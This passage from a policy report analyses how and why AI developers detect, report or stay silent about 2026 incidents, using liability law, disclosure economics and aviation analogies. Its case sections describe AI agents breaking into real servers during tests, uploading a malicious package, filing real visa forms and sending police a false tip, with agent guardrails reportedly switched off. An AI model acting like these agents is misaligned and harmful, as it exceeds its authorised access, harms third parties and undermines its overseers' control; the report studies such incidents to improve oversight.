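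Hugging Face, a company with no connection to Medicare, set off the search that eventually led to a warning for the Australian government. If it had missed the attack or kept quiet about it, OpenAI might have found the Medicare breach much later, or never.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The story reached the press in September 2026, so the test probably took place in the summer.

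The laboratory was running the test, so it would have been well placed to notice the incident first. If it did, it had to tell the developer before either could warn the three companies or a government. The previous chain of detection, reporting and onward sharing assumed that the developer detects the incident itself. When a separate tester is involved, the chance that a warning arrives also depends on whether the tester checks its records, whom its contract lets it tell, and whether each side leaves the warning to the other.

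The public waited two months, but Google or the laboratory may have told the three companies much earlier, so the delay does not prove that anyone withheld the information from them. The public might have waited even longer if a journalist had not asked, as the delay suggests.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's own account, covers four incidents that the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. In each, a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be a simulation. In one case the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where others could have downloaded it. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic had the records of these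 tests, so it was probably the first holder of the incident information. British government testers reported a separate incident and were probably the first holders in that case.

Anthropic made its first disclosure nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The timing may be a coincidence, but it would also fit a pattern in which one company's public embarrassment leads its rivals to check their own records.

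### Visa forms and a false police tip

In two further incidents at Anthropic, a model sent false or incomplete information to an American authority, which apparently did not know that an AI system had sent it. Neither incident involved a break-in.

The first incident involved the US State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but submitted the real one instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government and made it public in October.

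The department had the applications in its systems from May, but incomplete visa forms are common. Only someone who knew about Anthropic's test could recognise these applications as an AI incident.

The Philadelphia police were in the same position after an Anthropic model sent them a false tip in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the department in early October. The police complained that detection and reporting had taken roughly two months. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, and it notified the police between a few days and two weeks after finding it.

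Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company would have notified the government of a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". He also said that Anthropic had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. The Philadelphia case is roughly consistent with that timescale if it is counted from detection. But the police had a false tip on file for more than two months, and a prompt message at the end of that time could not undo any work they had already put into it.

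### The cases side by side

The table gives the most precise dates available. "Unclear" marks dates that are not established.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication | First holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | By 16 July, by the victim | Not needed; the victim knew | 16 July; OpenAI named 21 July | Hugging Face |
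| Three companies (Google) | Probably summer | Unclear | Unclear | September | Possibly the outside laboratory |
| Four test break-ins (Anthropic) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July to 9 September | Probably Anthropic |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | Unclear | By October | October | Anthropic |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | October | Anthropic |

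The developer was not always the first to know of an incident. Hugging Face recognised an attack that OpenAI had missed, and outside testers may have been the first to know in the Gemini case. In the Medicare, visa and Philadelphia cases, only the developer recognised that an incident had occurred.

Nobody recognised the Medicare breach for about eight weeks, or the false tip for two months or more. In both cases, more time passed before detection than between detection and notice. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are the only ones here with a usable date for every step. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs. Anthropic detected the tip so late that it was very probably not watching when its model wrote to the police.

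Few of the cases provide evidence about reporting between states. In those involving Hugging Face, the State Department and the Philadelphia police, the harm occurred in the developer's home country, the United States. Among the incidents with a known victim, only the Australian ones clearly involve a foreign government. Most of the evidence from 2026 about cross-border warnings therefore comes from one company's dealings with Australia, a US ally where the company wants to do business. A developer might behave differently towards a government that it distrusts or that has less to offer it.

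The known cases are also a biased sample. The table includes only incidents that were detected and then made public. OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations by early October, but only a handful of those cases have a published timeline. All three developers in the table are large American companies that have the resources to search their records and face press scrutiny. Transluce's discovery of attacks that OpenAI had not disclosed is direct evidence that the public list was incomplete.

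The bias affects the observed delays as well as the number of cases. An incident from June 2026 that takes a year to detect will come to light in June 2027, so by December 2026 only the June incidents detected within about six months could have appeared. The eight weeks that OpenAI needed to find the Medicare breach may therefore be short compared with the delays in cases not yet detected.

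## Legal liability as a reason to stay silent

A developer that finds an incident in its own records has to decide whether to tell anyone, and a more useful report can cause the company more legal trouble. Hoefer notes that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need those facts to prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use them to establish what the company knew and when.

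According to Information Age, OpenAI wrote in an email to Services Australia that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and had then read parts of internal files and created a small test file. The agency could use these details to work out where to look for the weakness, but by giving them OpenAI also came close to admitting that its system had entered and altered a government computer without permission.

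### Civil suits

On 29 September 2026 a non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California court over the attack on Hugging Face. LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also alleges that employees or officers caused this "with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", the latter meaning that they took care not to find out. LASST points to OpenAI's decision to switch off the agents' cyber guardrails and set them tasks that they could not solve as intended. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST also claims OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop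 its AI agents hacking again*).

The case depends largely on what people at OpenAI knew, and the best evidence of that is in the company's own records. A California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own, but a plaintiff who alleges knowledge still has to prove it. A report with a dated account of the first warning signs would make that knowledge much easier to prove.

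LASST, which was not the victim of the attack, sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, arguing that OpenAI's practices had forced it to divert work and resources to the incident. It wants an injunction that would bar OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to computers and from unfair practices that threaten serious public harm. A court order that made OpenAI change how it trains and tests models could cost the company more than compensating one victim. A company deciding whether to report an incident therefore has to consider potential plaintiffs beyond the people its agent harmed.

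The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that in July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, demanded computing power worth $100 million and every execution trace, the step-by-step record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither demand when the article appeared. A company may withhold such traces out of legal caution, but also because they can contain trade secrets.

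### Consumer protection and securities law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), this could cover a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. A report is therefore riskiest for a company that has already reassured its customers, because it may show that staff knew the assurances were wrong when the company gave them. A company that has made no such claims lowers its risk by reporting early.

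Securities law can also give a company a reason to stay silent. A company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. If a fuller report came later, shareholders who had bought in the meantime could use it to argue that the company had misled them. But a break-in at a small firm would seldom be material by itself for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent, and the four-day rule does not apply to developers without public shareholders.

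Both bodies of law can penalise a company for staying silent, but they can also expose it to liability if it speaks. Merken and Scarcella note, however, that a company may have no clear duty to make public alarming behaviour it discovers in testing if there is no data breach, consumer harm or effect on investors.

### Criminal law when nobody told the agent to break in

Computer-misuse offences usually depend on a person's state of mind. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. The basic offence in Australia's Criminal Code requires that a person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. It applies only to data protected by some form of access control.

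These conditions are easier to apply to a human intruder than to a model that gains access on its own. OpenAI had asked its agent to research medical spending, and there is no evidence that anyone told it to enter a server. The law does not treat the model as a person capable of intent, so a prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI's staff or the company as a whole had the intent. Australian courts can attribute intent to a company that authorised or permitted the conduct, including through a corporate culture that tolerated it. In the United States, according to Merken and Scarcella, the Justice Department could use existing fraud, securities and cyber statutes and argue that the developer recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct.

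Reporting an incident can add to a developer's liability for later incidents as well as for the one reported. After reporting one break-in by its agents, a developer can hardly claim that it had no idea they might attempt another, and each further incident it acknowledges weakens that claim.

When Australian Prime Minister Albanese announced the Medicare breach, he said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The government also considered referring the matter to the federal police.

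The facts were soon disputed. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived versions of the portal and found that its own code directed visitors to an address that required no login. If the agent had only followed that direction, the prosecution would have trouble showing that the data was behind an access control. OpenAI's email suggests it did more than that, since following a link does not normally make a server execute instructions or create files. Still, a missing login could help the defence argue that access was not restricted, or that nobody knew it was unauthorised.

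On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a review by its own agencies but withheld the full report, so the public does not know what the agencies concluded. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that, at the press conference, Albanese did not directly answer whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. In *Humans or robots?*, Taylor (2026) quotes the criminal lawyer Avinash Singh as saying that no current offence covers harm caused by an AI system without human intent or negligence. The government also seems to see a gap in the law, since it accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence.

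Under the proposed "failure to prevent" offence, a company would commit a crime if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone at the company meant the model to break in. Michael Duffy, an associate professor at Monash University, expects it would still be hard to prove fault and work out which harms were foreseeable, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, thinks civil penalties would be more useful and compares them to workplace safety law, where unreasonable conduct draws a civil penalty and reckless disregard can lead to criminal charges.

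The effect of such an offence on reporting would depend on how courts interpreted "reasonable steps". If searching old logs and warning victims quickly counted in a company's favour, the offence would encourage both. If prosecutors mainly used reports to list the safeguards that had failed, lawyers would be more nervous about candid reporting.

### The economics of self-reporting

Economists have studied this tension in other areas of law. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that the state can reward people for confessing without making the offence more attractive.

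Suppose the authorities catch one offender in ten and impose a fine of 100. Someone considering the offence expects to pay 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the authorities then offer a fine of slightly under 10 to anyone who confesses before an investigation, offenders do better by confessing. The offence still costs them about 10, so deterrence hardly changes, and the authorities no longer have to track down the people who confess. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit, because they swap a small chance of a large fine for a small, certain one.

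A safe harbour for AI developers would apply the same idea, but the model's assumptions fit them imperfectly. The model assumes that offenders know what they have done, whereas OpenAI took about eight weeks to recognise the Medicare breach. It also assumes that a single authority sets both fines. An AI developer may face regulators, prosecutors and private plaintiffs in several countries, and a discount from one does not bind the rest.

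In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) considered firms that do not yet know about their employees' crimes. Under strict liability, a company pays for these crimes however careful it was. Internal policing has two opposing effects. It prevents some crimes, which reduces the company's liability, but it also makes the remaining crimes more likely to reach the authorities, which increases it. If the second effect is larger, the company saves money by policing less.

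For example, suppose that a developer's agents cause ten incidents a year, each with a 0.1 chance of reaching the authorities, and that the company pays 50 for each one that does. Its expected liability is 10 × 0.1 × 50 = 50. The company then starts reviewing its logs, which helps it prevent two of the ten incidents but also creates records that raise the chance of each remaining incident reaching the authorities to 0.3. Its expected liability more than doubles, to 8 × 0.3 × 50 = 120, even though it causes fewer incidents.

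In the chain from company to affected state, Arlen's argument concerns *d*, the chance that the company detects an incident, while Kaplow and Shavell's concerns *r*, the chance that it reports one it has detected. Arlen considered several remedies, including making companies liable only if they policed themselves badly, reducing fines for those that policed themselves well, and preventing prosecutors from using what an internal investigation uncovers.

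OpenAI's log review shows that fear of liability does not always stop a company from investigating. But the review began only after Hugging Face had caught OpenAI's agents. By then, failing to investigate also carried a legal risk, as LASST's allegation of willful blindness illustrates.

### One decision, worked through

Suppose a company has found an incident and cares only about its expected costs. If it tells the authorities, it pays *L* in legal liability and loses *K* in other ways, such as lost customers. If it stays silent, it pays nothing unless the incident comes out, which has probability *q*. It then pays *M* in liability and *P* as a penalty for concealment. *M* may well exceed *L*, since the harm can grow while nobody deals with it.

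Telling is cheaper when

*L* + *K* < *q* × (*M* + *P*).

Suppose *L* = 20, *K* = 10, *M* = 30 and *P* = 20, in millions of dollars. These figures are invented because nobody has published real ones. Reporting the incident then costs $30 million and being exposed after staying silent costs $50 million, so reporting is cheaper only if *q*, the chance of exposure, is above 30 / 50 = 0.6. A company that puts *q* at 10% expects silence to cost only $5 million.

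The state could raise the penalty until telling cost less than staying silent. At *q* = 0.1, the penalty would have to exceed 30 / 0.1 − 30 = 270, more than 13 times its original level. Alternatively, a safe harbour could cut *L* to zero. Telling would then cost 10, and a penalty above 10 / 0.1 − 30 = 70 would be enough.

| Rule | Cost of telling | Telling pays if |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, *P* = 20 | 30 | *q* is above 0.6 |
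| Safe harbour, *P* = 20 | 10 | *q* is above 0.2 |
| No safe harbour, *q* = 0.1 | 30 | *P* is above 270 |
| Safe harbour, *q* = 0.1 | 10 | *P* is above 70 |

The safe harbour has such a large effect because the company pays *L* for certain if it reports the incident, but pays *P* only if it stays silent and somebody exposes it. When *q* is 0.1, removing one dollar of liability encourages reporting as much as adding ten dollars to the penalty. But the safe harbour is not enough by itself in this example. If *P* stays at 20, the company would rather risk an expected cost of 5 than accept a certain loss of 10 in customers and reputation.

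Legal maximums may keep *P* well below what the model requires. Australia has not set penalties for its planned AI rules. Olivia Shen, an expert on national security and AI, suggested in AAP's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) that the planned fines for social media companies, up to A$109.2 million, might serve as a benchmark. If *q* is 0.1 and *M* is A$30 million, a company facing a concealment penalty of that size would disclose only if disclosure cost it less than about A$14 million. Shen also warned that excessive penalties could deter investors, and that AI firms could leave a market as small as Australia's.

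The result depends heavily on *q*, and the incidents of 2026 give conflicting evidence about its value. Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that Australia might never have found the Medicare breach without the company's email, which suggests a low *q*. But one discovery can lead to others, as the attack on Hugging Face led to the discovery of the Medicare breach. Suppose that a company is hiding ten incidents, each with an independent 10% chance of coming out, and that exposing any one would lead investigators to all the others. The chance that all ten come out is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, which is just above the threshold of 0.6. The company would therefore do better to report them all, even though hiding each one seemed better than reporting it when considered alone.

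The model also omits customers who leave when an incident comes out against the company's will. If exposure brought the same 10 in other losses, the starting threshold would fall from 0.6 to 30 / 60 = 0.5. The model also assumes that a company reports only to save money, but some staff will want to warn a victim whatever the cost to the company, and some managers will worry more about this quarter's lawsuit than next year's exposure.

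### The case for safe harbours

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 also favour separating reporting from penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the Australian review recommends exploring protections for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses, "analogous to existing Limited Use protections".

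Australia's Limited Use rules cover information that companies voluntarily give the Australian Signals Directorate or the National Cyber Security Coordinator about cyber incidents. Those bodies can use the information to help with the response, but generally cannot give it to a regulator for civil enforcement against the company. This protection is narrower than immunity because the company remains liable for what it did, and a regulator can still use its own powers to get the same facts.

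The case for protection is strongest for near misses. A near miss harms nobody, so there is no victim whose claim the protection could defeat, and the main value of a report is what others can learn from it. Outsiders are also less likely to discover a near miss, so *q* is low and threats of punishment do little to encourage reporting. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate reporting systems for learning and for accountability.

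### The case against

A safe harbour that blocked private claims would improve reporting by preventing victims from recovering their losses. Hugging Face had to deal with an attack it did nothing to invite, and Services Australia's staff worked through the night to check its portal. A legislature can avoid this by waiving only the state's own penalties, but *L* then falls by less. Suppose the *L* of 20 in the worked example consists of 8 in penalties in the company's home state, 7 in private claims and 5 in penalties abroad. If the home state waives its penalties, the cost of telling is still 22. At *q* = 0.1, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed 190, compared with 70 under complete protection.

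Foreign liability is a particular problem for warnings between countries. The US government could promise not to punish OpenAI for an incident in Australia, but it could not stop an Australian prosecutor from using the report. A developer might therefore be more willing to tell its own government if that government agreed not to pass the report on.

Critics also worry that immunity rewards negligence, because a company that can escape liability by reporting promptly has less reason to build a secure test environment. In the worked example, the effect depends on which regime the safe harbour is compared with. Under the original rule with *q* = 0.1, the company stays silent and an incident costs it 5 on average. With a safe harbour and a concealment penalty just above 70, it reports and loses 10, so it has more reason to prevent incidents than under the original rule. With full liability and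 a penalty just above 270, it reports and loses 30. A safe harbour therefore weakens the incentive to take care compared with a harsh and credible regime, but can strengthen it compared with a regime under which companies usually escape liability by staying silent.

A company could also abuse the protection by waiting to report until a journalist calls. A legislature could prevent this by protecting only reports that arrive before the authorities or the press know about the incident. It could also exclude reckless conduct, but that would bring back some of the incentive to stay silent, because a company may not know in advance whether a court will call its conduct careless or reckless.

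### How aviation protects reports

Aviation has decades of experience with such conditions. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) maintains for pilots, air traffic controllers, technicians and others. In the best-known American scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, crews and others send reports to NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five years, the FAA generally waives the penalty, though it can still record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

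A closer parallel for AI developers is the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme for companies. An airline can avoid a civil penalty if it discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately and makes a lasting fix. The programme depends on the regulator enforcing these conditions. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks, then kept flying the 46 affected aircraft for several more days. An FAA supervisor allowed this, and the agency later proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

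These schemes mainly limit what the aviation regulator does. Injured passengers can still sue, and American courts have disagreed about whether plaintiffs can obtain an airline's internal safety reports. In 1997 a federal court in Florida gave such reports some protection in litigation over a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008 a court in Kentucky refused to protect such reports after a crash at Lexington.

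A plane crash leaves wreckage, flight recorders and radar tracks, so passengers' families can often prove their case without the airline's confidential reports. The victim of an AI agent may have only its own server logs, and may not know to search them until the developer's report arrives. A rule that kept the report out of court but allowed other evidence would weaken the families' cases relatively little. The same rule could come close to giving an AI developer immunity, unless it also let the victim use evidence that the report led it to find.

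## Competition and reputation as reasons to stay silent or to speak

Even if the law fully protected a developer, it could still lose business by reporting an incident. Rivals might learn something useful from the report, and customers or investors might leave. In the worked example on liability, *K* stood for these losses, and they were the only reason to stay silent under a safe harbour.

### What a report can give away

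A useful report has to describe the system that misbehaved, and the company may not have told anyone that the system exists. A detailed account of an unreleased model, such as the one behind the Medicare breach, could show a rival what the model can do and how OpenAI trains and tests it.

But a developer may sometimes welcome publicity about a powerful model. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, but also said the model had made leaps in completing tasks. Some investors probably cared more about those leaps than about the delay.

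In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a Stanford University lecture, Smith explains that a company gains from publishing good news if the news discourages competitors, but has a reason to keep quiet if it shows them an opportunity. An AI developer probably reveals little to competitors by admitting that its agent broke into a server, since several of them have agents that can do the same. The training method behind the agent is a more valuable secret. Competition is therefore a better reason for leaving technical details out of a report than for not reporting at all.

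### Customers, and rivals with the same problem

A business that wants an AI agent to work on its servers may avoid a developer whose agents are known for break-ins. It may instead buy from a competitor whose agents are no safer but whose logs nobody has checked. So the first developer to admit a common problem can lose customers to companies that have the same problem.

Once one developer has disclosed an incident, its competitors can stay quiet and try to win its customers, but those customers will now ask whether the competitors' agents do the same thing. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The companies may have been waiting for someone else to go first, or they may never have looked,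 and outsiders could not tell which.

### Commercial reasons to speak

A company may also speak because it expects somebody else to. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. In September 2026, for example, Transluce told the Canadian government about apparent attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June. Transluce did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI's agents, but ABC News reports that OpenAI gave Canadian officials an initial briefing. A company in that position can at least give its own account before officials reach a conclusion.

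Warnings also help other developers avoid the same failure. This is a weak motive for a company that cares only about its own sales, because its rivals share the benefit. The motive is stronger if one developer's accident could turn the public or legislators against the whole industry.

A developer can also use its own incident to argue for rules that would bind its competitors. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence that the entire industry needs stronger safety and cybersecurity standards. That may well be true, but such standards would also benefit OpenAI, which would otherwise have to pay for stronger safeguards while its competitors did without them.

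### What outsiders can infer from silence

In theory, silence should not help a company, because outsiders would assume the worst. Suppose that each company has a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that it knows this value and can prove it. If all of them stay silent, investors price each at the average, 0.5. Companies worth more than 0.5 then do better by publishing. The silent ones are now worth 0.25 on average, so those worth more than 0.25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst company has nothing to gain by publishing.

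Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explains why managers hold back information that would be of no use to a competitor. He argues that investors do not know whether a manager has anything to disclose. A manager who knows nothing cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for one who knows nothing.

Let *p* be the chance that a company is informed, meaning that it knows its own value. An informed company publishes if its value is above the price that investors give to silent companies, and stays silent if its value is below. That price is the threshold, *t*.

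To find *t*, work out what silent companies are worth on average:

- Uninformed companies make up a share 1 − *p* of all companies and are worth ½ on average.
- Informed companies below the threshold make up a share *pt* and are worth *t*/2 on average.

The price of silence is the average of these two groups, weighted by their size:

*t* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *pt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

Multiplying out gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

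*t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

If *p* = 0.5, then *t* is about 0.41. A company that knows it is worth 0.1 can stay silent and be priced at 0.41. Investors mark silent companies down from 0.5, but not to zero, because most of them have nothing to disclose. If *p* = 0.9, *t* falls to about 0.24.

For AI incidents, "value" can stand for how well a developer's agents behaved, and *p* for the chance that the developer has checked. A developer with a clean result has a strong reason to publish it, as Anthropic did at the Australian inquiry. A developer that found a break-in can keep quiet, and outsiders will have trouble telling it from one that never searched its logs.

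### How monitoring changes the inference

The same equation shows how many companies hide bad news at each level of *p*.

| Chance of being informed, *p* | Threshold, *t* | Companies that publish | Companies that know and stay silent | Share of silent companies that know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% | 9% | 90% |

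A duty to monitor AI systems and keep records raises *p*, the probability that a company has information to disclose, so fewer companies gain from staying silent. An outsider who suspects a silent company of hiding something is right about 29% of the time when *p* is 0.5, and 90% of the time when *p* is 0.99. At 0.99, only companies with very bad news still gain from silence.

But modest improvements in monitoring may increase concealment. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of companies that know and stay silent rises from 21% to 25%, because more companies have something to hide. More companies also publish, so outsiders still learn more overall. Concealment falls substantially only when nearly every company monitors its systems.

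Outsiders also have to know about the monitoring. If a company searches its logs in secret, it learns more, but outsiders have no more reason to suspect its silence. A public legal duty would change what outsiders expect of every developer at once. GovAI recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions to its developer. Both measures would make it harder for a company to claim that it could not have known.

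Without such a duty, a company can partly choose its own *p*. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms caused by AI, discusses this in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. McGregor had hoped that companies would contribute their own cases, but after eight years the shared system had not developed as intended. McGregor attributes this mainly to fear of liability. Many companies instead collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes about flaws in a model, which help engineers fix the product without anyone having to call the event an incident.

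McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That would probably make products safer, but it would leave other developers and foreign governments no better informed. McGregor's account is based on many conversations with companies and governments, not a survey, so it is better evidence that companies are reluctant to share incidents than of how common that reluctance is.

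### When disclosure is costly, or candour pays

Dye's model leaves out trade secrets. In an alternative that Smith attributes to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983), every company is informed, but publishing costs it an amount *c*. If companies below a threshold *T* stay silent, they are worth *T*/2 on average. A company at the threshold is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when *T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps the lowest fifth of companies silent even though everyone knows they are informed. On this model, better monitoring would not be enough, and a government would also have to protect the secrets in a report.

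*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models disclosure costs that vary from company to company and finds that investors value silent companies less as those costs fall. A regulator that offered developers a secure way to report could reasonably become more suspicious of those that never used it.

In practice, managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict. Smith suggests that they may want a reputation for candor or fear being sued for disclosing too late. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) extends Dye's model to managers who hide bad news only some of the time. In the example above, with *p* = 0.9, suppose investors believe that a company hides bad news only half the time. Its silence is then worth about 0.30 instead of 0.24. A candid company thus benefits whenever it has nothing to disclose, because investors are more likely to believe that its silence is innocent. The same trust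 would make it more profitable to hide something once, so a good reputation doesn't guarantee candor.

### Cyber-attacks that companies withheld

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, tested whether managers hide the worst news. They studied attacks on publicly traded American companies between 2010 and 2015, well before the four-day rule for disclosing material incidents. They compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they kept quiet about until outsiders discovered them.

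| Average fall in share value | Company disclosed the attack | Outsiders discovered a withheld attack |
|---|---|---|
| Over three days | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Over a month | 0.72% | 3.56% |

The larger fall could mean that companies had hidden the worse attacks, or that investors punished them for hiding anything at all. Amir and colleagues therefore also compared the attacks using the companies' own damage estimates and a severity index based on the type and number of records stolen. The withheld attacks were more serious on both measures.

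They estimated from the share prices that managers disclosed an attack once investors thought there was about a 40% chance that one had happened. This fits Dye's idea that suspicion forces disclosure. The companies that stayed silent had fewer financial analysts following them and weaker corporate governance, which suggests that scrutiny makes disclosure more likely.

The study cannot show whether firms benefited from concealing attacks, because it includes only the concealed attacks that later became public. If most never became public, the average loss for firms that concealed attacks was much lower than 3.56%. OpenAI also differs from the firms in the study because it has no public share price, though its private investors and customers can still react.

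### AI incidents in securities filings

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual filings by listed companies and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. But many of the passages were generic.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether companies also tell investors about actual incidents. They began with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and matched 307 to 21 companies listed in the United States. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the 307. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

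| Most specific disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or similar consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language was often a poor match, covering both the technology and the kind of harm involved in only 84 of the 278 cases. Most of the seven incidents in the first two rows had large financial effects or had led to legal proceedings. Zillow, for instance, reported charges of about $304 million from closing a home-buying business that relied on an algorithm. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 errors by generative AI, appeared specifically in a filing.

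The low count seems robust. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents without a specific disclosure and found nothing their search had missed. They also varied the time window and left out the companies with the most incidents, and between 92.5% and 99% of incidents still had no specific disclosure. The three cases in the second row are less certain, because a second coder, working independently, disagreed with all three classifications.

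These results do not show that the companies concealed anything. The database draws on media reports, so the incidents were already public, and many may have been too small to matter to investors. Dye's model does not explain this silence either, since it applies when outsiders are unsure whether a company has anything to disclose. The study does show that a foreign government could not rely on American securities filings to learn about AI incidents. It also excluded 243 incidents because they involved private companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private throughout the period.

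### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers could avoid some of these commercial costs by warning one another privately. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion of safety research, suggests that a company's lawyers and press staff might let it share information with other labs that they would not let it publish.

The Frontier Model Forum's six members have an agreement for this purpose. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, describes it as voluntary and restricted to member firms. It covers three categories of information:

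- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model, and the methods they use
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help build biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks or act autonomously.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models and preparing for incidents. Members may also use the information in training, for example to generate data that closes a known safety gap, but not to make a product more competitive. This limit addresses the fear of losing trade secrets, but it would be difficult to enforce because an engineer who has learned that a rival's approach works cannot easily forget it. The full agreement is not public,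 so outsiders cannot check what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

The Forum describes the first year's results as "promising" and credits the agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) adds that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance on cyber and biological risks. It does not give the number of exchanges or describe a failure that one of them prevented. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found the details of how the agreement was implemented and used unclear.

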